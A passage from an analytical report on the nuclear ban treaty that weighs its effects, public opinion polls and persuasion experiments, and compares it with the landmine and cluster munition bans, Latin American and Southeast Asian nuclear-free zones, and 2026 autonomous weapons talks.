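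Little in her proposals depends on the ban. In effect, she was asking its members to use their numbers to lobby for ordinary arms control. She wanted them to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their nuclear forces, resume talks on a successor to New START, keep their moratoriums on testing, and discuss how to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. This is close to the step-by-step agenda that nuclear-armed states said in 2013 the humanitarian initiative would distract from, but now they aren't pursuing it either.

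Supporters reply that the treaty has been in force for less than six years and that international rules often take decades to work. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. Anyone who concluded in 1976, six years after the NPT took effect, that they would never join would have been wrong.

The point about patience is fair, but the comparison with France and China makes the ban's prospects look better than they are. Both could join the NPT as recognised nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals. The ban requires nuclear-armed states to give theirs up, which is a far larger demand, so there is no reason to expect the same delay or outcome.

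Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African who presided over the review conference, argued at its opening that it "defies credibility" to think states could keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them, by design or by accident. That is a strong argument against relying on deterrence indefinitely, since even a small yearly risk adds up, but it doesn't show that a ban treaty will get rid of the weapons any sooner. If anything, it makes slow progress more worrying. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* (2026) calls the present risk of nuclear use arguably the highest since the Second World War. That is questionable, given the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but campaigners who believe it can't also be comfortable with a theory that needs eighty years to work.

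The time horizon also defends only part of the theory. Stigma might take decades to affect warhead numbers, but the theory predicted earlier effects: allies would attend meetings, more states would ratify the treaty and investors would leave. Of these, only divestment has continued, with reversals.

### What would have happened without it

Measuring the treaty's effect would require comparing the record above with what would have happened if governments had never adopted it, which nobody can observe. Usable warheads rose by about 300 after 2017. If they would have risen by 600 without the treaty, it prevented 300; if they would have risen by 300 anyway, it made no difference to the total. The rise might even have been smaller without the treaty, if the dispute over the ban made possessors or their allies more defiant.

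The large changes since 2017 have other obvious causes. China was expanding its arsenal, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington and Moscow had been accusing each other of breaking treaties for years. These pressures were so strong that a modest restraining effect from the treaty would not show in the totals. For the same reason, the treaty's critics can't show that it weakened deterrence or arms control.

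One way around this is to compare the United States, Britain and France, where campaigners can work freely and the treaty should put more pressure on governments, with the other six nuclear-armed states. Between January 2017 and January 2025, the usable stockpiles of the three Western powers fell by about 7 per cent, from roughly 4,500 warheads to 4,200, while those of the other six grew by about 9 per cent. On its face, this is what one would expect if stigma worked only on democracies.

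The comparison is misleading. Nearly all of the Western decline was American. According to US government figures, the American stockpile fell by almost 200 warheads in the year to September 2017, when the ban treaty opened for signature, and by only 74 more over the next six years. Most of the cut therefore reflected decisions that the Obama administration had made before the treaty existed. In 2021, the year the ban took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from a planned 180 warheads to 260. The group of six also includes India, a democracy whose arsenal grew.

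Direct evidence would be better than any such comparison, but no possessor has publicly given the treaty as its reason for cutting a weapon or deciding against one. Officials might have reasons to hide such an influence, but documents leaked when Washington took the treaty seriously, as the American paper of 2016 and the letter of 2020 show. The best evidence is probably in the records of allies that hesitated, from the Swedish government's deliberations before 2019 or the Dutch and German debates over hosting nuclear bombs, where ministers had to weigh the treaty against other considerations. Most of those records will stay closed for many years.

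## Surveys and experiments on public support for the ban

Most records of what allied ministers thought about the ban treaty are still closed, but voters' views are well documented. Public opinion is one way stigma is supposed to reach governments that won't sign. Polls have found majorities for joining in Japan and in nine NATO countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own. When researchers gave people arguments against joining, support fell sharply in the United States and stayed almost the same in Japan, and neither government has changed its policy.

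### What the polls asked

ICAN commissioned most of the European polls. In late 2020 it had YouGov ask about 1,000 people in each of six NATO countries whether "your country should join the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons" (ICAN 2021). Between 77 per cent (in Belgium) and 89 per cent (in Spain) said yes. *Why NATO Members Should Join the UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons* (Lennane and Wright 2021), a report for ICAN, lists polls for four of the five countries that host American nuclear bombs, but none for the fifth, Turkey.

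| Country | Poll on joining | Join | Don't join | Be among the first in NATO to join, despite allied pressure | Remove US weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | YouGov for ICAN, 2020 | 77% | 11% | 66% | 57% |
| Germany | YouGov for ICAN, 2019 | 68% | 12% | No figure | 83% (Kantar for Greenpeace, 2020) |
| Italy | YouGov for ICAN, 2020 | 87% | 5% | 76% | 74% |
| Netherlands | YouGov for ICAN, 2020 | 78% | 7% | 68% | 58% |

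The main question is fairly neutral for a campaign-funded poll, but it did not let people answer "yes, but only if others do". In September 2020 academics gave 1,603 Dutch adults that option and four others, and asked them to rate each one separately. Only 13 per cent thought the Netherlands should never join, while 59 per cent agreed with joining only when all the nuclear-weapon states did, and 48 per cent agreed with joining whatever other countries did. That last figure is 20 points below the share who told YouGov a few weeks later that their country should be among the first in NATO to join.

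Judging by the Dutch figures, the government was also less out of touch than campaigners suggest. Among voters for the four parties then in power, 67 per cent opposed joining the treaty alone. The three left-wing parties whose voters mostly favoured doing so won less than a fifth of the seats in parliament the following March.

Many people had thought little about the subject. The peace organisation PAX reported in *Majority of the Dutch say that The Netherlands must join the Ban Treaty* that 61 per cent of respondents to the Dutch YouGov poll didn't know their country hosted American nuclear weapons, and another 21 per cent were unsure. Support for joining had risen from 62 per cent in a similar poll in 2019, which PAX credited to growing public understanding. But a rise of 16 points in under two years, when most people didn't know the weapons were there, more likely means that many respondents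 did not hold their opinion firmly.

Wording matters even more in countries that have the weapons. The American campaign group NuclearBan.US (2019) published a YouGov survey that asked 1,355 Americans to choose between two statements. The first said the United States should work with the other nuclear-armed countries to eliminate all nuclear weapons "in line with the new treaty". The second said it should ignore the treaty and keep its weapons "regardless of what other countries think or do". This wording favours the first statement, because disarmament by everyone at once is easier to like than a treaty that no rival has signed, and the second statement sounds stubborn. Even so, only 49 per cent chose the first, against 32 per cent for the second. Among liberals, 71 per cent chose the first, compared with 26 per cent of conservatives.

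In Britain, 59 per cent wanted the government to sign the treaty in January 2021, according to a Survation poll that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament commissioned and published in *Nuclear ban poll shows majority want UK to sign treaty*. Four years later, YouGov found in *Western Europeans reluctant to develop nuclear arsenals* that 55 per cent wanted Britain to keep its nuclear weapons. Some people may have changed their minds in between, but the two majorities would also make sense if many people take "sign the treaty" to mean "everyone disarms together".

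### Arguing people out of it

People can give an opinion in a poll without holding it firmly. One way to test how firmly they hold it is to randomly assign some of them to read an argument against it, then compare their answers with those of people who read none. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) did this with 1,219 Americans in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. Three of their four messages gave the US government's reasons for rejecting the treaty, and the fourth, a group cue, relied on social pressure.

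Among respondents who saw no message, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men wanted the United States to join the treaty, or about 65 per cent overall. The effects below come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, in which Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results.

| Message | What respondents read | Change in support (percentage points) |
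|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| Security | The United States needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| Group cue | Other people like them oppose the treaty | −10.4 |
| Norms | The treaty could undermine the NPT | −8.4 |

Either of the two strongest messages cut support from a clear majority to slightly less than half. The standard errors are about 4.5 points, so chance could just about explain the effect of the norms message but not those of the top two. The security message worked mainly on women, whose support fell by 28 points, compared with 8 for men. Daarstad and colleagues report that the norms message made men more favourable to the treaty, but the change was under 3 points and is probably noise. Their check shows that the original calculations were sound, but not that a new sample of Americans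 would react the same way.

Herzog and colleagues found that the messages barely changed how people felt about nuclear weapons. Americans who heard the government's case stopped supporting the treaty but still supported the goal of eliminating the weapons. Officials therefore have an effective argument when they say they share the goal but reject the method.

In Japan the same approach failed. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) surveyed 1,333 people, all of whom read a paragraph explaining the treaty. In a baseline group of 260, 75 per cent then said Japan should join, 17.7 per cent said it should not and the rest were undecided. Before answering, each of four other groups read one further claim: that the treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella, that it had no effective way to verify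 disarmament, that it could damage the NPT, or that 74 per cent of people who had answered like them opposed it. The researchers had invented the 74 per cent figure and told participants so afterwards. Support in these four groups stayed between 72 and 75 per cent.

With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a shift of up to about 7 points, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the biggest American effects. The baseline may be a little high, since the survey ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, starting on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, and a poll by the broadcaster NHK had put support at 66 per cent.

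The most likely explanation for the contrast is that Japanese people had already made up their minds. They hear from survivors of the bombings every August, and their government had been making these arguments for two years. Many of the Americans were probably hearing of the treaty for the first time, so they came to support it and then changed their minds within a few minutes.

The main limit of such experiments is that they measure persuasion over a few minutes, with only one side speaking. In a real debate, campaigners would respond, voters would hear each argument many times, and some effects would fade by the next day. The American result shows that the government has arguments that could win over part of the public if it needed to, but not what support would be after a year of debate, which Washington has never had to face.

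### Approving a nuclear strike

A public that wants to ban nuclear weapons might still accept their use in a crisis. In 2013 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one 45 per cent.

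Sagan and Valentino tested a harder case in 2017, modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, losing 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb. When the civilian toll rose to two million, 48 per cent still preferred it. Later experiments found substantial support for nuclear strikes in other Western democracies.

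These scenarios favour nuclear use, because respondents read that the weapon will work and are given only one, unattractive alternative. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support for Their Use* (Peace Science Digest, 2022) summarises a later American experiment in which Koch and Wells changed some of these conditions. Vivid information about the consequences of an attack lowered support for it, and so did an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation. This is encouraging for the humanitarian initiative, whose method was to describe the consequences. But people also became more willing to support an attack when the president had decided on it, and in a real crisis they would hear from the president first.

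Japan is again the exception. In a 2018 experiment that Baron and colleagues cite, 85 per cent of Japanese respondents would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan. Akiyama (2026), in *Talking Points*, describes a 2023 survey of 1,200 people, taken after the invasion of Ukraine, in which only 19 per cent thought the United States should retaliate with nuclear weapons for an attack on Japan. Yet nearly 87 per cent called the American alliance critical to Japan's security, and a similar share valued the nuclear umbrella. Most Japanese people seem to want the protection of a nuclear threat without wanting anyone to carry it out. A government can keep relying on deterrence despite that view as long as nobody has to decide whether to carry out the threat.

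### Growing support for other deterrents

Most European polls on the treaty date from before 2022. Since then, pollsters have asked about a European nuclear force independent of the United States, an idea close to the opposite of the treaty.

Nicoli (2025), in *Deterrence Without Federation?*, reports an April 2025 Ipsos survey that asked 9,026 people in six countries whether they favoured "a EU joint nuclear deterrent, independent of the United States". Fifty-eight per cent were in favour and 12 per cent against. Support was lowest in Germany (50 per cent) and Italy (52 per cent), which both host American bombs. Two months later, a Forsa poll for Internationale Politik put German support at 64 per cent (Defense News, *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds*, 2025). Kobzová and Zerka (2026), in *Home alone*, conclude from a May 2026 European Council on Foreign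 Relations survey of 19,481 people in 15 countries that Europeans generally favour an independent deterrent and that Danes and Italians are warming to the idea. The British, once firmly against sharing their arsenal, are now evenly split on it.

Nicoli suspects that the wording of ICAN's 2018 poll on hosting American weapons was biased. His own question about a shared European arsenal has a similar weakness, because it leaves out the cost and who would decide to fire. Nearly 30 per cent of respondents chose "neutral", and only 27 per cent wanted the EU to become a federal state, though Nicoli thinks a shared arsenal would need deeper political union. Expressing support for a European bomb in a survey takes as little commitment as expressing support for a ban.

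The two sets of polls are hard to combine because they come from different years. But if German opinion on the treaty has not changed since 2019, at least 32 per cent of Germans want their country to join it and also want a European nuclear deterrent, which the treaty would forbid. So either many Germans hold both views or support for the ban has dropped. Campaigners need to know which, but nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions.

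Opposition to hosting American nuclear weapons has held up better. In YouGov's 2025 survey, only 19 to 29 per cent of people in the western European countries polled, including Germany and Italy, approved of having them on their soil. Euronews' *Where do Western Europeans stand on nuclear weapons* (2025) puts opposition to hosting at 76 per cent in Spain and 73 per cent in Sweden. Support for a national arsenal was also low, at 28 to 37 per cent in the five countries that have none. The opposition to hosting could reflect stigma against nuclear weapons, but part of it is probably distrust of the United States, which only 11 per cent of Europeans in the 2026 survey saw as an ally.

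Most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. 김 (2026), in *국민 65% “핵무기 보유해야”… 사관학교 통합엔 58% 반대*, reports a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people in August 2026 that found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent opposed. A three-country survey by KEI (2026) found 68 per cent of South Koreans in favour if North Korea's programme continues. Distrust of the United States doesn't fully explain this, because other surveys have found more support for a national bomb among South Koreans who trust the American commitment. In Japan, which also faces North Korea, nearly 70 per cent of respondents in Akiyama's survey opposed acquiring nuclear weapons.

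### Whether governments respond

Public opinion could put pressure on governments to join the treaty, but so far it has put little. To have an effect, support has to survive security arguments, and politicians have to suffer politically for ignoring it. In Japan, support has survived those arguments, but politicians have not suffered for ignoring it. Baron and colleagues expected that Japanese leaders would be unable to avoid the treaty, and suggested that they might at least send a delegation to its first meeting. The government stayed away from that meeting and from the next two, in 2023 and 2025. In 2019, even among supporters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, 72 per cent wanted Japan to join, so many people evidently back the party despite disagreeing with it about the treaty.

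South Korea's government has also resisted its public, but there the public favours acquiring nuclear weapons. The think tank CSIS surveyed officials, parliamentarians, academics and executives, and 75 per cent of the South Koreans were against acquiring them or unsure, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). In this case, the government's refusal to simply follow the polls probably helps campaigners for the ban.

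Politicians can ignore these majorities because few people vote on the issue. In a 2026 survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, Europeans' main worry was a new economic crisis. *The next generation(s) of Europeans facing nuclear weapons* (Pelopidas, 2017) found that young Europeans were concerned about nuclear weapons but felt unable to affect what happened. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025), however, concluded from an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials that public opinion shapes what such people believe and prefer. The experiment varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. But it concerned the use of weapons in a crisis, when officials would expect the whole country to be watching, and a decision not to sign a treaty gets much less attention.

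Public opinion has mattered most where a parliament took it up. In 2015 Dutch campaigners collected more than 45,000 signatures to force a debate, and the pressure from parliament that followed helped send the Netherlands to the treaty negotiations. In January 2020 Belgium's parliament voted 74 to 66 against a motion to remove American nuclear weapons from the country and join the treaty. In 2019 the German campaigner Xanthe Hall complained in ICAN's *Polls* that Germany's governing parties "are having none of it", despite a large public majority for joining. Two years later a different coalition agreed to observe the treaty's meetings.

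These effects are real but limited to attendance and a near miss. They also depend heavily on which parties hold power and how threatened voters feel. Germany had stopped observing by 2025.

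## Comparison with other weapons bans: landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear-free zones and autonomous weapons

Voters, allies and investors have so far done little to change how nuclear-armed states behave. Campaigners for the ban treaty had expected more, partly because similar campaigns had worked against other weapons. Groups of mostly smaller states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China, and some countries that stayed out changed their practice anyway. All five recognised nuclear powers also accepted limits in Latin America's nuclear-free zone. In November 2026, however, Russia and the United States stopped a majority from starting treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

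### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and can still do so decades after a war. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with rules for particular weapons, tightened the restrictions on mines. They could not agree on a ban, because they decide by consensus. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban.

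Governments that wanted a ban wrote the Mine Ban Treaty with help from the Red Cross and campaigners, and settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked the Oslo conference for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States never joined. Russia, China and India also stayed out.

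Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty has no inspectorate, so members report on themselves and campaigners' researchers check the reports. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, though Greece and Ukraine were well over a decade past their deadlines for doing so. The researchers also listed 12 producers outside the treaty, but thought only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively making or developing mines.

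The United States is the best example of a country that changed its behavior without joining the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that for more than two decades the country made no new mines, transferred none and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance.

### Bower's argument

The landmine ban is a central case in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), by the political scientist Adam Bower. Bower argues that a treaty can work without the strongest states, though many scholars assume it needs their support, because it sets a precise standard by which governments can judge both members and non-members. Members can't help an ally outside the treaty break the rule in joint operations, and diplomats and campaigners cite the rule whenever someone breaks it. Great powers generally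 want a reputation for respecting law, so they move closer to the rule or explain why they need an exception. Bower found a more contested result in his other case, the International Criminal Court, which could put a great power's own soldiers on trial.

The American record fits this account, but the treaty can't explain all of it. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, although campaigners were already active by then. It also had little use for new minefields in Iraq or Afghanistan, where its own troops had to patrol. The treaty probably had more influence on presidents' stated goals. Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the military found alternatives, George W. Bush dropped that goal, and Barack Obama limited American use of mines to Korea. The treaty gave presidents more reason to keep reconsidering how closely they could follow its terms.

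So Bower seems right that a treaty can influence states that reject it. The landmine case shows this most clearly for a country that could easily give up the weapon, but it doesn't show what the same country would do if it badly wanted the weapon back.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. After CCW members again failed to agree on a ban in 2006, Norway started separate talks, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

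Campaigners did well in the cluster munition talks by shifting the burden of proof. When several governments sought exemptions for models that they said were reliable, campaigners challenged them to prove that any given model was accurate and reliable enough to spare civilians (Human Rights Watch 2025). Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears explosives, had found that about 10 per cent of bomblets failed to explode on impact, and that a quarter of those with self-destruct devices did not work as intended. Anyone could check a claim about reliability by counting unexploded bomblets in a field, but there is no equivalent test for claims about nuclear deterrence.

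The drafters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions made one large concession in Article 21, which lets members fight alongside allies that still use these weapons. This allowed most NATO members to join. The nuclear ban treaty has no such clause, and no NATO member belongs to it.

Members have destroyed more than a million stockpiled cluster munitions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The United States did not join, but weeks after the Dublin conference the Pentagon promised that from 2019 it would use only models with a dud rate of 1 per cent or less. The United States used cluster munitions very rarely after that. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop production, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get sales approved. This is better evidence of stigma having a financial effect than any yet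 found for nuclear weapons.

US restraint on cluster munitions was already weakening before the war in Ukraine. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped its deadline to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions because it had not found replacements in time and was again considering the possibility of war in Korea.

### Since 2022

Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used cluster munitions in Ukraine since Russia invaded in February 2022. Human Rights Watch (2025) counts at least seven US transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine announced between July 2023 and October 2024. The United States also announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines in late 2024. The Biden administration excused the mine transfers as a "limited exception" to its policy, which suggests that the norm against mines still has some influence.

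The Trump administration has largely stopped making excuses for its policies on landmines and cluster munitions. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that lets American forces use mines anywhere in the world, Abramson reports. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports signs that the United States plans to make cluster munitions again. It also describes a three-year contract from September 2025 for Israel to make them and send them to the United States. American funding for clearance has also fallen, and a freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted work in several regions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

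Members have begun to leave too. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025, the first time any state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. The same month, the defence chiefs of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland joined them in April. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were out by the end of 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

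Human Rights Watch counts both the convention and the stigma it has attached to cluster munitions as the biggest accomplishment, and cites the response to Lithuania's withdrawal as a sign of that stigma. Condemnation by 47 governments certainly is such a sign, but it didn't bring Lithuania back or discourage five countries from leaving a second treaty within a year. A government that thinks it may have to fight Russia seems willing to accept other governments' disapproval.

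The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't let a country withdraw in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was "suspending" the treaty. Members replied in December that the text doesn't allow suspension. The withdrawal rule therefore restricts a country under attack more than its neighbours, which could leave in time, and it gives a government that expects a war a reason to withdraw early. The nuclear ban treaty has a similar withdrawal clause.

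Withdrawals have damaged both treaties, but the damage is still fairly limited, and every country that has left is near Russia. The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, including recent members Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The cluster convention has 112 after Vanuatu joined, according to the Danish charity DanChurchAid. But a paper for the convention's own review conference acknowledges that states are joining more slowly (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

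Casualty figures show that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions work well among states that have remained members, but poorly on non-members at war. Researchers recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, about 10 per cent more than the year before and the most in five years. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) reports that none of the five countries that used cluster munitions that year had signed the convention banning them.

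### Tlatelolco and its protocols

Mines and cluster munitions are conventional weapons that dozens of armies hold. The best example of rules about nuclear weapons that nuclear-armed states accepted is the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-free zone. The region's governments had learned from the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 that a superpower's weapons could make them a target. Mexico led the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in February 1967. Anduiza (2026) recounts in *Latin America's Long Game* that more than 20 countries signed at first and that every country in the region eventually ratified it.

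Members promise not to make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons. The drafters put what they wanted from outsiders into two separate protocols:

- Protocol I is for states that govern territory in the region: the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands. They agree to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons.
- Protocol II is for the nuclear-weapon states. They agree to respect the zone, not to help anyone break its rules, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

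Britain ratified Protocol II in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. Protocol I, which required the United States to exclude nuclear weapons from Puerto Rico and its base at Guantánamo Bay, took longer. The United States didn't ratify it until 1981, and France until 1992.

The protocols succeeded mainly because they required so little. After the Soviet missiles left Cuba, no outside power had nuclear weapons based in the countries that joined, and Washington welcomed a rule that would keep Soviet ones out. The treaty lets ships carrying nuclear weapons pass through, and each member decides whether to admit them to its ports. No nuclear-weapon state had to cut its arsenal or give up deterring a nuclear-armed rival. These states also attached their own interpretations when they signed. The United States, for instance, declared that a member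 that attacked it with a nuclear-armed state's help would be breaking the treaty, so Washington could reconsider its promise.

The drafters also avoided giving anyone a veto. In principle, the treaty would take effect only once all the outside powers had ratified the protocols, but each member could waive that condition for itself. Most did, so the zone operated from 1969, a decade before the Soviet Union accepted it. Mexico and its partners could then try to persuade the remaining powers one at a time. Each ratification made the remaining refusals more conspicuous. China also had a reason of its own to accept, since it wanted support from developing countries in the 1970s.

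The protocols faced a test in 1982, when Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Some British warships sailed south with nuclear depth charges aboard, which the government admitted only in 2003. The government said it had not broken its promise because the weapons had never entered the territorial waters of the islands or of any South American country. That may have been true, but no one in the region could have checked at the time.

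Anduiza calls the Treaty of Tlatelolco a viable alternative to the faltering nuclear order. The treaty is a good model for states that want to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, but a much weaker one for reducing existing arsenals, because the nuclear powers joined on the understanding that their arsenals would stay as they were.

### A zone they refused

The ten countries of Southeast Asia signed a more ambitious treaty, the Treaty of Bangkok, in December 1995. It also has a protocol for the five recognised nuclear powers, but by mid-2025 none of them had signed the protocol.

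The Southeast Asian zone covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their land and territorial waters. Exclusive economic zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, so the zone includes much of the South China Sea, where several governments have competing claims. Under the protocol, outside states would also agree not to use nuclear weapons anywhere inside the zone. If the United States accepted this, an American submarine in those waters could not lawfully fire a nuclear weapon even at a target outside the zone. This would constrain American war plans, which have depended on the navy moving freely through the region.

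In 2011 the five powers and the Southeast Asian governments thought they had settled their differences, and they planned a signing for July 2012. It fell through when Britain, France and Russia announced reservations that the region's governments would not accept. China has said it is ready to sign, which is easier for China because it gains from any rule that restricts American submarines near its coast.

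The two zones are fairly comparable because both groups of states wanted similar protection from the same five powers. All five eventually agreed in Latin America, where they could do so without changing their plans. They refused in Southeast Asia because at least some of them would have had to change their plans there.

### Autonomous weapons: one week in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. CCW members have discussed such weapons for more than a decade. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on elements for a possible treaty or other instrument, though American and Russian negotiators had weakened many of them. More than 70 states then said they were willing to start negotiating a binding treaty in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous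 weapons* (2026).

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate for an expert group, open to all, to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. The seven states left the prohibitions to be decided in the talks. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, cites a count of 130 countries in favour of a treaty and correctly predicted that the United States and Russia would push for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline.

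The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist binding rules. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). *Killer robots* (NPR, 2026) reported that the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. But a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish it within one year.

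Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed after that.

| When | What states would commit to |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative phrase in dispute, and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law |
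| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, the diplomats announced a compromise to hold two more years of talks on rules that may or may not be binding.

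Løvold's account needs some care because he works for Lex International, a pro-treaty advocacy group founded by Beatrice Fihn, formerly of ICAN. The sequence of drafts from the closed meeting comes mostly from him, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and NPR both report the same outcome he does.

Campaigners were dismayed by the loss of "negotiate", but a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention had such a mandate, under a resolution that Russia had sponsored. That mandate named a convention as the goal, though, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva text doesn't say what kind of instrument states will produce, and it requires consensus. These two differences matter more than the verb because they let Russia or the United States accept two years of talks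 and still block a treaty at the end.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's assessment seems more accurate, because the majority gave up the binding protocol, the prohibitions and the word "negotiate" in a single night and got a non-binding deadline in return.

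### Leaving for the General Assembly

Supporters can now take the subject to a forum where they can vote, as others did with mines in 1996 and nuclear weapons in 2016. Løvold thinks they will have to. They could ask the General Assembly to convene a treaty conference, or one government could invite willing states to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. They almost certainly have enough support. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. However, agreeing to consultations commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

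The Geneva mandate makes this harder. Governments that want to avoid a dispute with the United States can argue that talks are already under way and that everyone should wait until 2028. The same argument kept fissile material talks in the Conference on Disarmament for decades.

It is harder to say whether a treaty without the main military powers would achieve much. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons are unlike nuclear ones because individuals, armed groups and criminals can buy or even build some of them. This makes a treaty among willing states more useful, since members could control sales and components on their own territory, but also riskier for them, since a member might face an enemy with weapons it had given up. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, who supports effective rules, said that states need assurance that restraint won't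 harm their legitimate security interests. After the mine withdrawals, other governments will probably ask for the same assurance.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Military value of what outsiders would give up | Who is outside | Visible victims | Can others check? | Forum | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Low for the United States, high for states that fear a land invasion | About 35 states, including the United States, Russia, China and India | Thousands a year | Use fairly well, hidden stocks poorly | Separate conference with voting | Long American restraint, now reversed |
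| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Moderate, and high in an artillery war | The United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Israel and others | Hundreds in most years | Use fairly well, hidden stocks poorly | Separate conference | American restraint until about 2023, heavy use by Russia and Ukraine |
| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Low | None of the five recognised nuclear powers | None from nuclear attack in the region | Members' nuclear material well, visiting warships hardly at all | Regional talks | All five ratified Protocol II |
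| Southeast Asian zone, 1995 | Higher, because of naval operations | All five in mid-2025 | None from nuclear attack in the region | Members' nuclear material well, submarines hardly at all | Regional talks | No signatures by mid-2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | No treaty yet, with the United States and Russia opposed to binding rules | Some, but it is hard to prove that a machine chose the target | Poorly, since a software change can make a piloted drone autonomous | CCW, by consensus | Two more years of talks |
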